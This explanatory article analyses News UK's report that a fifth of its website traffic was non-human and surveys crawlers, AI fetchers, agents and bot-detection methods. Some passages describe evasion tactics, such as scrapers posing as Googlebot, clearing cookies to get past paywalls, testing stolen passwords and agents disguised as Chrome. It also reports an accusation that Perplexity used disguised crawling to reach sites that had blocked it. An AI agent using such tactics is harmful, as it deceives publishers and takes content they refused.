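# News UK's report that a fifth of its website traffic was non-human

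## What did News UK say about its traffic?

News UK is the British newspaper company that publishes The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and The Sun on Sunday. In September 2026 its chief technology officer, Tom Jackson, told a conference in London that about a fifth of the company's traffic over the previous six months was non-human, meaning it came from software rather than people. He said News UK judged around a third of this traffic, or 6% of all traffic, to be malicious and blocked it.

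Publishers care how much of their traffic is human because advertisers pay for human attention and only people buy subscriptions, while every visitor, human or not, uses the publisher's servers. AI companies also use software to collect newspaper text from the same pages that readers open. A figure from one of Britain's largest newspaper groups is therefore useful, but it comes from a remark in a panel discussion and no published method for it has been found, so most conclusions drawn from it have to be inferences.

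### News UK and its owner

News UK belongs to News Corp, an American media group that also owns The Wall Street Journal, the book publisher HarperCollins and large property-listing sites in Australia and the United States. News Corp had revenue of $9.03 billion in the year to June 2026. About a quarter came from its News Media division, which consists mainly of News UK, the New York Post and its Australian papers.

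According to News Corp's *Appendix 4E* (2026), a stock-exchange filing that contains the group's annual report, News UK's papers account for roughly one-third of national newspaper sales in the UK. They reach about 29 million people across print and online, or about 60% of the country's adult news readers. News UK runs two websites for The Sun and one for The Times and The Sunday Times, along with mobile apps.

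The two pairs of papers have different business models. The Times and The Sunday Times sell subscriptions, and News Corp (2026) reported in its August results that they had 681,000 digital subscribers at the end of June, up from 640,000 a year earlier. For The Sun, it instead reported a worldwide audience of 65 million users in June 2026, down a quarter from 87 million in June 2025.

### Bots, scraping and the units of traffic

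A bot is software that requests web pages without a person directing each request. Search engines have long used bots to find out what is on the web, and AI companies now use them too. Scraping is the automated copying of content from web pages. A bot can visit a site without scraping it, for instance to check that a page still loads. British publishers object to the copying, especially by bots whose operators do not identify themselves. InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* describes a surge of these bots that "extract content, data and value" from British sites.

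Website traffic can be measured in several units. A request is one call to a server, for example for a page's text, an image or a script. A page view is one page loaded. A session, which media companies often call a visit, is one visitor's series of actions. Some companies also count unique users, the number of different people (in practice, different devices) over a period. News Corp reports visits and users separately. In the year to June 2026, The Wall Street Journal had 130 million visits a month from 35 million unique users, or nearly four visits each.

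The bot share of a site's traffic depends heavily on whether traffic is counted in sessions, page views or requests, because bots do not behave like readers. Suppose a site has 80 human sessions and 20 bot sessions in an hour. Each person opens 2 pages and each bot opens 10. A person's browser makes 30 requests per page to fetch the text, pictures and scripts, while a bot makes one request per page for the text alone. In this invented example, bots account for 20% of sessions, about 56% of page views and 4% of requests.

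| Unit | People | Bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Page views | 160 | 200 | 56% |
| Requests | 4,800 | 200 | 4% |

All three shares are correct for the same hour. Real bots vary more than this (some run a full browser and fetch everything a person's browser would), so the shares could be closer together or further apart on a given site.

*Adapting to AI* (2025), an article by The Chancery Lane Project, gives a small real example. The project is a non-profit that publishes legal clauses on climate change. Around the start of 2025, its staff noticed that visitors were opening many more pages and spending less time on the site. They used monitoring tools to trace 71,600 visits between May and July 2025 to bots and AI agents. The article gives the share as 15% of "visitors" in one place and 15% of "all website traffic" in another. Those two shares would differ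 if traffic were counted in pages and each bot opened more pages than a person did.

### The panel and the two accounts of it

Press Gazette, a trade publication that covers British journalism, runs a yearly Future of Media Technology Conference. At the September 2025 conference, speakers from the Daily Mail, Bauer Media, PA Media and the software company Admiral agreed that publishers were getting no meaningful value in exchange for AI bot traffic (Tobitt, *AI referral traffic 'not making up for search losses'*, 2025). The next conference took place at a London hotel on 10 September 2026. The programme announced in August included Jackson and Carly Steven, who directs search optimisation and editorial e-commerce at the Daily Mail (Ponsford, *FT CEO Jon Slade to kick off Future of Media Technology Conference*, 2026).

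Jackson and Steven spoke on a panel about the "AI traffic dilemma" with Brian Alvey, chief technology officer of WordPress VIP, which supplies publishing software to large organisations. Press Gazette published Jackson's remarks thirteen days later, on 23 September.

Tobitt (2026) reported in *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months* that about a fifth of all News UK traffic over "the last six months" was non-human. News UK blocked around a third of that amount because it judged it to be "malicious bot traffic". Jackson said the company was currently blocking 6% of its traffic. He said bot attacks had been even higher before News UK deployed new protection technology, which had made its sites "less of a target". He also described a move from blocking known AI bots to admitting only approved ones, but thought even the new approach was not nuanced enough.

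Tobitt quotes Jackson directly on the 6% but paraphrases the fifth and the third, each with an "about" or an "around". The fifth covers a past six-month period, while the 6% is what News UK was "currently" blocking. Jackson joined the two with a "so", which suggests that he took them from the same data, but he could have been combining a half-year average with a more recent figure.

The Media Copilot, a site about AI in journalism, published a second account on 25 September. *News UK finds one in five website visits came from bots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) takes its main figures from Press Gazette, and according to the site, AI drafted the text before human editors reviewed it. The article is therefore weak evidence for exact wording, though it is the only source for some of what Jackson said. According to the article, the non-human share of traffic was "significantly higher" when News UK first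 deployed its protection software, and fell as the company tightened its defences.

The two accounts differ slightly on what had been higher. Tobitt wrote of bot attacks, which would be some or all of the malicious traffic. Abu-Fadel wrote of "the figure", which in context is the whole non-human share. Attacks could fall by half while the overall share barely changed, if other bot traffic held steady. Jackson's explanation, that better defences made the sites a less attractive target, is plausible under either account, but nobody outside the company can check it without the earlier number or a date for the change.

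The headline on the second account also changed the claim from "traffic" to "visits". A visit is a session, and nothing in the Press Gazette report indicates that Jackson was counting sessions. In the invented hour above, bots accounted for a fifth of sessions, more than half of page views and a twenty-fifth of requests. The body of the article keeps the word "traffic", so an editor or a drafting tool probably changed it to make the headline livelier, but a reader who sees only the headline gets a more definite claim than Jackson made.

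Part of the panel was about how often News UK's journalism appears in AI products. Jackson said that Google, including its AI features, seemed to favour material that does not date, such as travel pieces in The Times and health pieces in The Sun, while ChatGPT seemed to favour timely stories. He warned against building a strategy on this because the pattern could change in three months. He also said, according to Abu-Fadel, that News UK had not seen a "cliff edge" fall in traffic because of AI. None of these remarks is a measure of bot visits to News UK's sites. An article can appear in a chatbot's answers many times after a bot has collected it once.

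### Working the numbers

A third of 20% is 6.7%, which would normally round to 7% rather than 6%, so at least one of Jackson's numbers is approximate. The fifth may have been 18%, a third of which is exactly 6%, or it may have been 20%, with the blocked part making up 30% of it. Either would be normal rounding in a spoken remark, and there is no reason to suspect a mistake.

If the 20% and 6% figures are accurate, about 14% of all traffic was automated and not blocked. This is an inference, since neither account gives a figure for the bots that News UK let in. It assumes that the 6% covers everything the company blocks, which is how Jackson's sentence reads. But a publisher may also block bots that it doesn't consider malicious, such as an AI crawler that identifies itself but has no licence. If News UK left those out of the 6%, less than 14% of traffic was automated and let in.

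Because News UK blocks some bots, the best estimate from these remarks is that bots make up closer to 15% than 20% of the traffic it serves. Of every 100 units of traffic that reach the company, 20 come from bots. News UK blocks 6 of those, which leaves 14 bot units out of 94, or 14.9%. If the starting share is 18% instead, 12 of the 94 come from bots, or 12.8%.

That estimate assumes that the total includes blocked attempts, which it may not. *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights* describes a tool from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. The tool shows site owners their overall bot and human traffic, and separately the volume of bots that succeed in reaching content. If Jackson's fifth were a share of served traffic only, bots would make up 20% of that traffic, and the blocked attempts would be additional. His reported words don't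 fit this reading well, because he described the blocked traffic as a third of the non-human traffic, which places it inside the fifth.

A total that includes blocked attempts is more likely to count requests, or sessions as a security system defines them, than pages, because a blocked bot never loads a page and so would not ordinarily produce a page view. If the unit is requests, one scraper that is blocked and tries again a thousand times adds a thousand requests to the 6%. The blocked share would then measure the number of attempts, and readers could infer little from it about how many separate bots or operators made them. This is a guess based on News UK's wording, and a brief clarification from the company could overturn it.

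### What the accounts leave out

Neither account gives the unit behind the one-fifth figure, which is the most serious gap. Other organisations that measure bots do give a unit. For example, TollBit, a company that tracks bots on publishers' sites and charges the bots for access, counts requests, and a Press Gazette chart of its data shows requests made by Google's crawler since October 2024. Without a unit, readers cannot reliably compare News UK's figure with such measurements. They also cannot convert it into an absolute number of bots, because News Corp's audience figures for News UK cover readers, subscribers and unique users, but not total requests, pages or visits.

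It is also unclear which traffic the figure covers. Tobitt used "website traffic" in the headline and "all News UK traffic" in the text. The main difference between the two is apps, which matter because 70% of Times subscribers now use the app, as Abu-Fadel reported. App traffic probably has a smaller share of bots than open website traffic, so including it would lower the overall share. If the websites had 100 units of traffic, 20 of them from bots, and the apps added 25 units from people, bots would make up 16% of the total. The figure may or may not include the group's radio brands, such as talkSPORT and Times Radio, which have their own websites.

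The bot share may differ widely between News UK's papers, which a single company-wide figure would not show. The Sun's sites serve a mass audience and The Times keeps most of its journalism for subscribers, so there is no particular reason to expect the same bot share at both. If The Sun had 90% of the traffic and an 18% bot share, The Times could have a 38% bot share and the company-wide figure would still be 20%. It is just as possible that The Sun has the higher share. News Corp publishes a count of unique users for The Sun but not for The Times, so even the sizes of their online audiences can't be compared on a common measure.

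"The last six months" has no exact dates. Counting back from the conference, the period would begin around 10 March 2026, but Jackson may have meant the last six complete months or the period of some internal report. The dates matter because the share had apparently been higher earlier. Neither account says when the new protection was introduced, so the share may have fallen during the six months or before they began. For example, if the share had been 30% for two months and 15% for the next four, it would average a fifth, assuming equal traffic each month, and the current share would be well below the headline figure.

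Jackson's reported remarks also don't include the AI companies' share, although the panel's subject could lead people to read the whole fifth as AI traffic. Jackson said "non-human", which covers search engines and every other kind of bot. Some of the traffic News UK lets in may well come from OpenAI and Meta, since both have licensing deals with News Corp, but they might equally receive the articles another way and have little need to visit the sites. Based on these remarks alone, AI companies could account for anything from almost none to most of the fifth.

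## What kinds of automated visitor come to a news site?

News UK's one-fifth figure covers programs that do very different jobs. Some bring readers to the papers, some copy articles for AI companies, and some try to break into subscribers' accounts.

Google distinguishes crawlers from fetchers in its guidance to site owners. A crawler discovers and scans pages automatically, on its operator's schedule. A fetcher typically makes a single request because a person has just asked for something. Crawler traffic therefore depends mostly on how much a site publishes and how often the operator checks it, while fetcher traffic depends on what people are asking about.

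### Search crawlers

Search engines run crawlers, such as Google's Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, to find pages and keep their indexes up to date. Crawlers visit news sites frequently because the pages change often. Google may return to a news homepage every few minutes but wait a month to revisit a page that has not changed for years.

One visit can involve many requests. Google's crawlers load a page's images, scripts and other files to render it as a reader's browser would, and the median mobile page now has more than 60 files. If Googlebot loaded a homepage of that size in full every five minutes, it would make 288 visits and over 17,000 requests a day. The real number is probably lower, because Google stores files it has already downloaded and reuses them.

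In return the publisher gets referrals, which are visits from people who follow a link on another service. Some publishers value referrals enough to let search crawlers read articles that people have to pay for. Google's crawlers stay out of subscriber pages by default, but a publisher can give them the full text and still show human visitors a login screen.

### The bots that AI companies declare

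The large AI companies publish lists of their bots and what each is for. Most now have separate bots for collecting training data, building a search index and fetching pages to answer users' questions. The table shows the main ones, based on documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. The last column gives each company's policy on whether bots that fetch pages for users obey robots.txt, the public file that lists what bots may collect from a site.

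| Company | Training | Search | User requests | Do user-requested bots obey robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | No separate bot | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others | Generally not |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Not always |
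| Amazon | Amazonbot | Amzn-SearchBot | Amzn-User | Not always |

The AI search company Perplexity uses PerplexityBot for search and Perplexity-User for user requests, according to Akamai's classification. Akamai delivers websites and sells protection against bots.

Training crawlers collect text in bulk to train AI models. In principle a company needs to copy each article only once, but a newspaper publishes new ones every day, so the company has reason to keep sending its crawlers back. Training crawlers made up 63% of the AI bots that Akamai saw at media companies, and fetchers another 25%, according to IT Brief UK's *AI bots hit publishers as referral traffic plummets* (2026).

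Publishers without a licensing deal get very little in return from training crawlers. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, The Telegraph's head of search optimisation, said publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange" (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites*). Amazon offers independent creators who let Amazonbot crawl their sites a possible extra 1% commission on sales and some free hosting, but neither would matter much to a national newspaper.

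AI search crawlers build the index a chatbot picks its sources from, so the publisher may get a citation and a link. If a site opts out of OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI leaves the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, though it can still appear as a navigational link. Emmons, who leads a data team at Akamai, found this category hard to define because AI search bots sometimes behave like crawlers and sometimes like fetchers.

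A bot's name does not always show what its operator will do with the page. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. Meta-ExternalAgent collects pages both to train AI models and to index content in Meta's products. Amazonbot collects pages for Amazon's products in general, and Amazon may also train AI models on them. These overlaps matter when counting visits by purpose, because Amazon's and Meta's AI bots made the most website visits in the year to 29 May 2026, according to *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* (Brooker, 2026).

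Fetchers get particular pages when someone needs them. In July 2025 data from Cloudflare, ChatGPT-User's requests rose and fell in a daily cycle, as you would expect if people's questions drove them. A big story could therefore bring a burst of fetches to one article, unless the AI company reuses a stored copy. The answer may link to the article, but the user has less reason to open it after reading the answer. *Protecting Publishing*, Akamai's summary of its research on the industry, describes fetchers as a particular concern for this reason (Gomez, 2026).

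AI agents can do more than fetchers, such as move through several pages, click buttons and fill in forms to complete a task for a person. Some run on the AI company's servers and identify themselves, as Google-Agent does. Others run on the user's computer. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), Perplexity's Comet browser appears to request pages from the user's machine while identifying itself as Chrome, so its visits look like an ordinary reader's. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on recognising agents, found that even Cloudflare's specialist detection software caught only one of the seven agents tested. How much the publisher gains depends on the task. An agent might take out a subscription for someone, or it might open ten articles and load advertisements that nobody sees.

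### Marketing, checking and archive bots

Many bots have little to do with AI. AhrefsBot maps the links between websites for Ahrefs, a company that sells data to people who want their pages to rank higher in search results. It goes through large sites repeatedly to see what has changed. The publisher gets nothing directly from these visits, although its own marketing staff may pay for the data.

Uptime checkers request a page at fixed intervals so that the publisher or one of its suppliers can confirm that it still loads. The directory Botcrawl lists one from Amazon, the Route 53 Health Check Service. A checker that requests a page every 30 seconds makes 2,880 requests a day.

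Advertising companies send bots too. Google's AdSense crawler reads a site's pages to choose relevant ads for them. Another Google bot, AdsBot, checks pages that advertisers link to, with the advertiser's permission. OpenAI now has OAI-AdsBot, which visits only pages that someone has submitted as ads on ChatGPT. It would visit a newspaper's site if the paper advertised a subscription on ChatGPT.

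Social networks and messaging apps also fetch pages to make link previews. When someone shares a Sun article on Facebook, Meta's FacebookExternalHit collects the title, description and picture. The preview may bring in human readers.

Archive bots copy pages for preservation or research, but AI companies can also use some of these archives. CCBot gathers pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that AI developers have used for training, so many publishers treat it as an AI bot. In the analysis Tobitt reported in January, only nine of the 50 biggest news sites allowed CCBot.

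### Scrapers, stolen passwords and paywalls

Third-party scrapers copy articles for a buyer, which may be an AI company whose own declared bots the publisher has refused. TollBit names Firecrawl and Apify among the services that fetch pages for AI developers. It also describes companies such as Browserbase and Hyperbrowser, which rent out cloud browsers for AI agents to control. The rented browsers usually present themselves as ordinary browsers running Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome. In *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, Tobitt (2026) mentions a "$1bn" content trading market that deceptive bots supply. The publisher isn't paid for these sales and usually can't find out who bought the articles.

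Some bots visit a news site only to test stolen passwords. Criminals take email addresses and passwords leaked from one site and use software to try them on another, because many people reuse their passwords. These bots call the login page repeatedly, and most attempts fail. The few that succeed give the criminals working subscriber accounts, which they can use or resell. The Times and The Sunday Times are obvious targets because they sell subscriptions.

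Other bots try to get round paywalls without an account. One method is to erase the cookies that a site uses to count free articles, so that each visit looks like a reader's first. Another is to pose as a search engine's crawler. If a site shows Googlebot the full text and checks only the visitor's name, any scraper that calls itself Googlebot can read it too.

### Google's double role

Googlebot collects pages for Google's search index, and Google also uses them in its AI features. These include AI Overviews, which are generated summaries in search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions like a chatbot. Google may use the data from one crawl several times, so a single visit can help an article appear in search results and also supply a summary that makes readers less likely to click on it. The publisher cannot tell from the request how Google will use the page.

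Google-Extended is a setting, not a separate AI bot. A site can name it in robots.txt to keep its content out of the training of future versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google collects content with its existing crawlers, so Google-Extended never appears in a site's traffic records. The setting doesn't keep articles out of AI Overviews. For a long time, a publisher could avoid those only by giving up ordinary search visibility too. On 3 June 2026, under an order from Britain's competition regulator, Google launched a separate switch for its AI search features. PPC Land (2026) reported that it applied at first to the UK. The switch controls where pages appear, so Googlebot would presumably keep visiting a site that used it.

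Google may also be collecting some pages live to answer questions. Buttle (2025) suggests this in *AI bots appear to be replacing human traffic on publisher websites*, citing a rise in Googlebot's requests after AI Overviews reached more than 100 countries in October 2024. The timing fits but isn't strong evidence. Google attributes the growth in its crawling over the years to more complex pages with more files to load. Buttle also helps produce reports for TollBit, which has a commercial interest in the matter.

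Counts of AI bots often leave out Googlebot. The January analysis that Tobitt reported did so, and TollBit's *State of the Bots* excluded search-indexing bots from its first index of AI user agents. Suppose Googlebot makes up 8% of a site's traffic and declared AI bots make up 3%. The AI share is 3% if Googlebot counts only as a search crawler, and 11% if it counts as an AI bot. The 11% figure is misleading because Google would need to make many of those visits for search anyway, but the 3% figure leaves out a company that uses the articles in AI answers every day. It would be clearer to report Googlebot separately.

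### Which bots could be in News UK's 14% and 6%?

News UK blocks non-human traffic equal to 6% of its website traffic and appears to let in roughly another 14%. Any breakdown of these shares by type of bot is an inference from what each bot does and what the publisher gains from it.

Search crawlers are almost certainly in the 14% that News UK lets in, since a newspaper group that refused them would lose its search traffic. Uptime checkers, link-preview bots and most advertising bots are probably there too, so a large part of the 14% could have nothing to do with AI. It may also include the declared bots of OpenAI and Meta, which have licensing deals with News Corp. Google's AI features would get pages through the 14% in any case, because they share a crawler with search. AhrefsBot could be in either group, depending on whether anyone at News UK finds its data useful.

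The 6% most plausibly contains password testers, bots that use false names and scrapers that hide what they are. It may also contain unlicensed AI crawlers, if News UK or its security supplier labels those malicious. Akamai found that evasive scrapers produce nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots, which suggests that disguised scrapers could easily outnumber named AI bots among News UK's blocked visitors. But Akamai's customers also block or slow ChatGPT-User far more than OpenAI's training and search crawlers, which suggests that many sites turn away even bots that identify themselves accurately. Since some evasive scrapers work for AI companies, the "malicious bot" and "AI scraper" categories overlap, and AI scraping could make up most of the 6% or hardly any of it.

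Some bots probably don't appear in either figure. A crawler that obeys a refusal in robots.txt requests little besides that file, and Amazon's bots may rely on a stored copy of it for up to 30 days. A publisher could therefore refuse several AI companies and see almost no trace of them in its traffic. But a scraper that passes for a reader is counted in the 80% that News UK treats as human. The Media Leader noted that an analysis by 51Degrees, a company that identifies the devices and software visiting websites, had the same problem, because scrapers working for AI companies would be counted as either other bots or people.

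### Does a visit on a person's behalf count as non-human?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon justify letting their user-requested bots bypass robots.txt in much the same way, by saying that a person asked for the visit. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation said ChatGPT-User would comply with the file, PPC Land reported. Their argument has some force, because a web browser is also software that requests pages for a person, and nobody expects it to consult robots.txt. Google Read Aloud, one of Google's fetchers, loads a page at a user's request and reads it out, so it would be odd to say that no human was behind the visit.

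Publishers object that a chatbot usually gives the person an answer instead of the page. The user doesn't see the advertisements or subscription offers, and may never learn much about the newspaper. The comparison with a browser is also weaker when the AI system chooses the pages. A reader who opens an article in a browser has decided to visit that site, whereas a chatbot user may have asked a general question and let the software pick five sources. Some of these visits also serve the AI company. According to Meta's documentation, Meta-ExternalFetcher also helps the company evaluate and improve its AI agents.

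The dispute became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised methods to reach sites that had blocked its bots. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* describes the accusation and reports that Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account of its use of third-party crawlers.

Claude-User visits sites because a person has asked Claude something, yet Anthropic has it obey robots.txt. An AI company can therefore believe that a visit stands in for a user and still let the site refuse it. Whether to count the visit as human is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the count is for. An advertiser paying for human attention to a page should treat the visit as non-human. A publisher that wants to know how many people its journalism reaches has a reason to count these visits too, but separately from human ones, since one answer may draw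 on many pages.

Whether visits by fetchers and agents acting for people count as human could move News UK's figure by several points. Suppose these visits make up 3 of its 20 non-human units. Counting them as human would lower the non-human share to 17%. If they stay in the non-human total, and News UK has mistaken another 2 units of agent traffic for readers, correcting that mistake would raise the share to 22%.

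The definition also affects how the figure changes over time. Suppose a site has 80 human page views and 20 bot page views, and the people behind 5 of the human views start asking a chatbot instead. If each question leads to one fetch, the bot share rises from 20% to 25%, although total page views and the number of interested people are unchanged. If a fetch is treated as standing in for its user, as in the AI companies' view, the share stays at 20%. If the share were measured in requests and the fetcher asked only for the text, the change would be tiny under either definition.

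## How does a publisher tell a bot from a person, and how wrong can the count be?

However News UK defines non-human traffic, its software has to identify it from indirect evidence. Some evidence, such as the visitor's stated name and network address, comes with the first request, and more comes after the page has loaded or the visitor has asked for other pages. Each bot the software misses lowers the reported non-human share, while each person it mistakes for a bot raises it.

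### The stated name and the network address

A request normally includes a user agent, the name a browser or bot gives for itself. A publisher can easily check this name against a list of known bots to identify the search engines and AI companies that use their real names.

Simple checks like this still account for much of the blocking on the web. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four automated browser set-ups. One of these, a Chromium browser running without a visible window, was blocked on 15% of sites, compared with 7% for the others. Of the blocks that affected only this set-up, the researchers traced 75% to its request headers, which are the lines of information, including the user agent, that a browser sends with each request.

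The sender writes the user agent, so a name check misses any bot that gives a browser's name. It also misses bots that nobody has added to the list. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites with various defences and sent 12 tools to them, from simple download programs to AI agents. A filter that used a recommended list of bot names stopped only one of the three download programs. Bots can also give a browser's name for reasons other than disguise. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, Meunier and Major (2026) note that an agent running on Chromium may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

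A publisher can check the name a bot declares against the network address its request came from. Large operators publish the addresses their bots use, so the publisher can look for the address on the operator's list. It can also look up the domain name registered for the address and check that the domain belongs to the operator and leads back to the same address. A scraper that falsely calls itself Googlebot fails both checks.

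These checks can expose a fake Googlebot, but they can't show whether a visitor calling itself Chrome is a person. Beyond that, the publisher can only check what sort of network the visitor is using. Many bots run in data centres, but a few people also browse through them, for example on an employer's private network. An AI agent on someone's own laptop has the same IP address as its owner. Even agents that run in the cloud can be hard to trace to a data centre. Two that Fayolle and colleagues tested each arrived from more than 30 networks, and an address-checking service identified only 1% or 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres.

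In *Web Bot Auth*, a proposal for a new standards group, Nottingham (2025) wrote that the usual ways to identify bots are user agents, network addresses and reverse lookups, and that all of them have limitations.

### Signed identity

That proposal led the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, to set up a working group called Web Bot Auth. The group aims to let bots prove who they are with cryptographic signatures.

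A bot's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. Before each request, the bot uses the private key to sign a few details, including the name of the site and the signature's expiry time. It sends the signature along with the web address of the public key. The publisher's server fetches the public key, stores it for later requests, and uses it to check the signature.

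A scraper can copy a user agent from public documentation, but it can't produce a new valid signature without the private key. Someone who intercepted a signed request might be able to reuse it for a while, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also explain that a valid signature shows only that the signer holds a key published at a particular address. The publisher still has to decide who is behind that address and whether to admit them.

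Most requests are unsigned, including nearly all of those from human readers, so a missing signature doesn't tell the publisher whether the sender is a person. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group rules out work on distinguishing people from bots that don't sign their requests. Signatures could therefore make the count of declared bots more accurate, but they wouldn't reveal how many disguised bots a publisher has mistaken for readers.

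Web Bot Auth was not yet a standard in September 2026, and it was behind schedule. The IETF approved the working group on 23 October 2025 and planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. At a meeting that November, several participants objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could publish someone else's public key at their own address. The current draft recommends that anyone who publishes a list of keys also sign the list with each key, to show that they hold the matching private keys. The draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, was still in its first version as a working-group document on 1 September and expires in March 2027.

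Some bots already sign their requests. Fayolle and colleagues found signature headers on visits from ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's cloud-based browsing agent.

### Traits of the connection and the browser

If a visitor looks like an ordinary browser, the publisher can check whether its technical details match that browser's. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports. The message's contents depend on the software, so the publisher can spot a program that identifies itself as Chrome but connects like a download tool.

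Once the page has loaded, a script can read many more traits, such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 cores, an unusual number for a home computer, in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues and in those for *FP-Agent*. Disguising a bot can make it easier to detect, because altered traits often contradict each other. Several tools that Fayolle and colleagues tested became easier to detect when they turned on the tools' "stealth" modes.

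To compare these kinds of evidence, Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of 1,370 recorded visits and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. The classifier had to identify each visitor as a person or a particular tool.

| Evidence | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Connection greeting | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Address and greeting | 80.6% |
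| Browser traits | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

A publisher should not expect 99% accuracy from this method. All the human visits in the test came from two Linux machines belonging to the researchers, whereas a newspaper's readers use thousands of combinations of device, browser and settings. In one respect, though, the test was harder than a publisher's task, because mistaking one agent for another counted as an error even though both are bots.

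Browser traits were less reliable in *FP-Agent*, which compared seven AI agents, each run through 1,000 trials, with 56 students. A classifier that used only browser traits scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The main problem was that three agents had identical traits when run on the same type of computer. None of the students' browsers matched an agent's, but the students used their own computers, and the researchers cautioned that real readers and agents might well overlap. An agent that works inside a reader's own browser would share most of that reader's traits.

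A publisher may also recognise a bot and let it in. Gundelach and colleagues found that 46% of sites checked for properties that exist only in automated browsers, but only about a third as many blocked even the set-up that was blocked most often.

### Tests in the browser

If it is still unclear whether a visitor is a bot, the site can set a test. Some tests run silently and examine how the browser behaves. Others make the visitor's computer do a small calculation, which takes almost no computing time for one reader but adds up for a bot that opens millions of pages. The most familiar tests ask the visitor to tick a box or solve a puzzle.

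Tests reliably stop bots that can't run scripts. All three download programs failed the calculation test that Fayolle and colleagues set, because the test needs a working browser. AI agents have working browsers, and some of them got past every defence in the study, including puzzles. Passing a test is now much weaker evidence that a visitor is human than it was a few years ago.

Tests can also turn readers away. Cloudflare (2026) reported serving its tests 7.67 billion times a day, up from 2.14 billion in 2023. Readers can fail because their computer's clock is wrong or their browser is out of date. Cloudflare showed its error screens to eight people in eight countries and found that some gave up, even when trying again would have worked. Eight people are too few to estimate a failure rate. But if a publisher counts every unfinished test as a bot, readers who give up will inflate its bot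 share.

### Patterns of behaviour

The last kind of evidence is what a visitor does over time. A bot may open hundreds of articles in alphabetical order, or request a page every 30 seconds all night. Within a page, scripts can record how the visitor scrolls, types and moves the mouse.

Behaviour was by far the strongest signal in *FP-Agent*, where it raised the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.999. The students typed slowly and unevenly. The agents pasted whole phrases, filled in boxes without typing or pressed keys a few milliseconds apart, and their pages jumped where a person's would have scrolled smoothly.

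These results probably overstate how well the method would work on newspaper sites. The visitors in the study had to book flights, shop and write forum posts, all of which involve typing or clicking. Someone reading an article may only scroll, which leaves less to measure, and a fetcher that requests one page and leaves shows no pattern at all. The method could also mistake a reader for a bot if a password manager fills in the login form without any typing. The researchers acknowledged that a developer could make an agent behave more like a person.

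### How well do commercial detectors work?

News UK relies on a commercial detection system, so tests of commercial products are more relevant than researchers' tests of their own classifiers on their own data. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of commercial products. The researchers bought visits from 20 sellers who advertised realistic, undetectable traffic. They gave each seller a different secret web address, so they could be confident that every request to those addresses came from a bot.

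One study recorded 507,080 bot requests between September and November 2023. DataDome, a commercial detection service, caught 55% of them, and a rival called BotD caught 47%, although DataDome advertised 99% accuracy and BotD 99.5%. The advertised figures could still be right for ordinary traffic, where most visitors are either people or bots that make no effort to hide. DataDome caught 97% of the requests from one large seller of bot traffic and 20% of those from another, so a single detection rate for a product means little unless the reader knows which bots it was tested on.

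Catching more bots usually means wrongly flagging more people as bots. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote extra rules to detect contradictory browser traits. The rules cut the number of requests that got past two bot-detection services by 48% and 45%, but also wrongly flagged about 3% of real users. On a site where 80% of traffic is human, that error alone would add about 2.5 percentage points to the reported bot share.

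These products may have improved since 2023, but so have the bots, as Cloudflare's poor result against AI agents in *FP-Agent* suggests.

### Why server logs and analytics disagree

A newspaper could get very different figures for its bot share on the same day, depending on whether it used server logs or analytics.

A server log has an entry for every request that reaches the server, whoever sent it. Page-based analytics works differently. The publisher puts a small script in each page, and the visitor's browser has to run that script before the visit appears in the analytics. Fayolle and colleagues note that many crawlers and fetchers, including OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, collect only the page's text and run no scripts. Their visits appear in the log and are missing from the analytics. (Some readers block analytics scripts, so a few people go missing as well.)

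Suppose a server delivers 100 pages, of which 75 go to people, 15 to bots that run no scripts and 10 to bots with full browsers. A publisher that identifies every bot in the server log will report a bot share of 25%. The analytics script runs on only 85 of the pages. If the analytics company filters out 4 of the 10 bot views among them, its report will show 81 page views. Six of those, or 7%, are from bots but look like human views.

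Jackson's figure of a fifth seems to include blocked traffic, so it probably didn't come from page-based analytics. Subtracting a fifth from the 65 million users News Corp reports for The Sun would therefore be a mistake. If that number comes from page-based measurement, as published audience figures usually do, it already leaves out most simple bots.

Advertising companies also filter out bots, because advertisers don't want to pay to reach them. The Media Rating Council, an American body that accredits audience measurement, divides "invalid traffic" into two levels. General invalid traffic is what routine filters can find, for instance by checking user agents against the trade body IAB Tech Lab's list of known bots. Sophisticated invalid traffic, such as a bot posing as a reader, takes more advanced analysis to find.

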